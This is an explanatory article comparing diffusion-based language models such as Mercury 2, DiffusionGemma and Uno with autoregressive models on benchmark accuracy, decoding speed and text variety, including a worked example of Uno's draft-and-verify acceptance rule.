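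Mercury 2 is the strongest diffusion model in Google's comparison. At its high reasoning setting, it beat DiffusionGemma on 13 of the 16 benchmarks with scores for both, tied on one and lost on two. One of the losses was on Natural2Code, Google's private programming test, where Mercury 2 scored 79.1 per cent and DiffusionGemma 94.0. In some cases on that test, Mercury 2 got stuck in its reasoning and used up its 50,000 tokens without answering, which may explain part of the gap.

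Mercury 2 beat Gemma 4 on AIME 2026 and both competitive programming tests, and lost on the other 13 benchmarks. A diffusion model can therefore outscore a good autoregressive one on hard problems. But Inception Labs hasn't disclosed Mercury 2's size, so it may be a bigger model than Gemma 4. Inception Labs also hasn't published an autoregressive counterpart, so nobody outside the company can separate the effect of diffusion from the effects of scale and training.

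### Uno keeps the autoregressive model's text

*Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (Sahoo, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) took a different approach. Its model, Uno, uses diffusion only to predict the text an ordinary autoregressive model would generate. Uno combines an 8-billion-parameter autoregressive model, trained on about 23 trillion tokens, with a small set of extra weights, called adapters, trained on 7 billion tokens. Sahoo had also led the work on MDLM.

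Uno drafts several tokens at once by running the network with the adapters on. It then runs the network again with the adapters off to get the autoregressive probability of each drafted token. Uno keeps each drafted token with a probability equal to its autoregressive probability divided by its draft probability, and always keeps it if that ratio exceeds one. At the first rejection, Uno draws a replacement from the tokens that the draft had made too unlikely, discards the rest of the draft and starts again.

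Suppose the draft gives "dawn" and "noon" 50 per cent each, while the autoregressive model gives them 80 and 20. Uno always keeps a drafted "dawn", but keeps a drafted "noon" only 40 per cent of the time and otherwise replaces it with "dawn". "Noon" therefore appears in 20 per cent of texts, as it would from the autoregressive model alone. A poor draft makes Uno slower but doesn't change the probabilities of the words it writes.

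The table shows some of the comparisons in Sahoo and colleagues' paper. They ran DiffusionGemma themselves and took Mercury 2's scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis.

| Benchmark | Uno | Mercury 2 | DiffusionGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 86.3 | | 70.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 77.1 | 77 | 70.7 |
| GSM8K | 95.4 | | 95.1 |
| AA-LCR (questions about long documents) | 68.0 | 36 | 19.7 |
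| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 68.4 | | 18.7 |

These results show that a strong 8-billion-parameter autoregressive model can beat larger diffusion models on accuracy, especially on long tasks. They contain no evidence about the quality of diffusion text, because Uno's text is autoregressive. They also leave out Gemma 4, DiffusionGemma's parent, so they can't show whether DiffusionGemma did badly on software repair because of diffusion or because Gemma 4 was weak at it too. On AIME 2026 and GPQA Diamond, Gemma 4's scores in Google's tests were higher than Uno's.

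Sahoo and colleagues list a temperature of 1 for DiffusionGemma instead of Google's recommended schedule. Their scores were still within 3 points of Google's on AIME 2026, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K and HumanEval, so the temperature setting seems to matter little on these tests. The exception is Humanity's Last Exam without tools, the one benchmark on which Google's converted model appeared to improve on Gemma 4. NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* model card lists 11.0 per cent for DiffusionGemma and 8.7 for Gemma 4. Sahoo and colleagues measured 9.2 for DiffusionGemma, which reduces the gain from 2.3 points to 0.5.

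*K2-Horizon* (November 2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model with Uno adapters also beat DiffusionGemma on every test. The paper shares whole sentences with the Uno paper, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

The Uno paper has a more informative comparison of several models that began as Qwen3-8B. Adding Uno adapters to Qwen3-8B does not change the text it generates, so the model with adapters serves as the autoregressive baseline. SDAR and OPDLM were converted to generate text by diffusion. I-DLM drafts by diffusion and checks the drafts from left to right, but its training also changed the original weights.

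| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with Uno adapters | 96.4 | 76.7 | 94.8 |
| SDAR | 72.0 | 10.0 | 75.6 |
| OPDLM | 71.2 | 14.7 | 59.8 |
| I-DLM | 96.8 | 69.6 | 93.3 |

SDAR and OPDLM, the two conversions that write by diffusion, lost most of their parent's ability at competition maths, while I-DLM, which has a left-to-right check, lost little. Sahoo and colleagues took the OPDLM and I-DLM figures from those models' own papers, and the settings may differ, so the exact sizes of the losses are uncertain. Google's test showed the same pattern, though DiffusionGemma lost far less than SDAR or OPDLM, which suggests that a better conversion can avoid much of the loss.

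### Speed depends on who measures it

Claims about speed vary even more than claims about accuracy. Sahoo and colleagues measured tokens per second on one H200 graphics processor, first with a single request and then with as many as would fit. Mercury 2's figures again come from Artificial Analysis, and the second of them is for only about ten simultaneous requests.

| Model | One request | Many requests |
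|---|---|---|
| Uno | 405 | 5,255 |
| DiffusionGemma | 836 | 1,136 |
| Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion 14B | 290 | 2,794 |
| Mercury 2 | 769 | 1,197 |

DiffusionGemma was twice as fast as Uno for a single user, but Uno was almost five times as fast under heavy load. Google reported about 1,480 tokens per second for DiffusionGemma with one request, while Sahoo and colleagues reported 836. Google used lower numerical precision, which speeds up the arithmetic, and generated shorter texts. For Nemotron, NVIDIA's diffusion model, Google reported 49 tokens per second and Sahoo and colleagues reported 290. Google ran it purely by diffusion, while Sahoo and colleagues let it draft by diffusion and check the draft from left to right.

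Sahoo and colleagues also capped Nemotron's answers at 8,192 tokens, while Uno and DiffusionGemma could write up to 131,072. That limit may partly explain Nemotron's low scores on hard problems in their tests, such as 46.7 per cent on AIME 2026.

### What accuracy leaves out

Benchmark accuracy averages the scores of single answers, so Amin and colleagues' argument about scores that grade one text at a time also applies to it. For example, accuracy does not measure the failure of a model that writes the same story every time it is asked for one about a ferry.

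Many techniques that raise benchmark scores also make the generated text less varied. Greedy decoding, which usually gave LLaDA and Dream their best accuracy, is the extreme case. DiffusionGemma's second training stage raised its scores but also lowered prediction entropy and roughly halved the length of its answers. The benchmarks don't measure whether users find the shorter answers clearer or miss the detail.

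These benchmarks don't measure style either. IFEval checks whether a text follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit, and HumanEval runs the code without checking whether it is readable. DiffusionGemma nearly ties with Gemma 4 on IFEval, but readers might still notice a difference in its prose, such as the less varied wording that Zhang and colleagues found in smaller diffusion models.

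Human preference data would address both questions. Google's results for DiffusionGemma, the Uno paper and Bertolani and colleagues' study all rely on automatic scoring and include no human ratings of open-ended writing. In Franca and Tong's study, nine readers compared generated texts, but the texts came from small models and were only 35 words long. In the most useful experiment, readers would choose blind between texts that DiffusionGemma writes by diffusion and texts that the same weights write from left to right, with temperatures set so that both sets are equally varied. Google has published the weights, so any research group with a suitable graphics processor could run this experiment.
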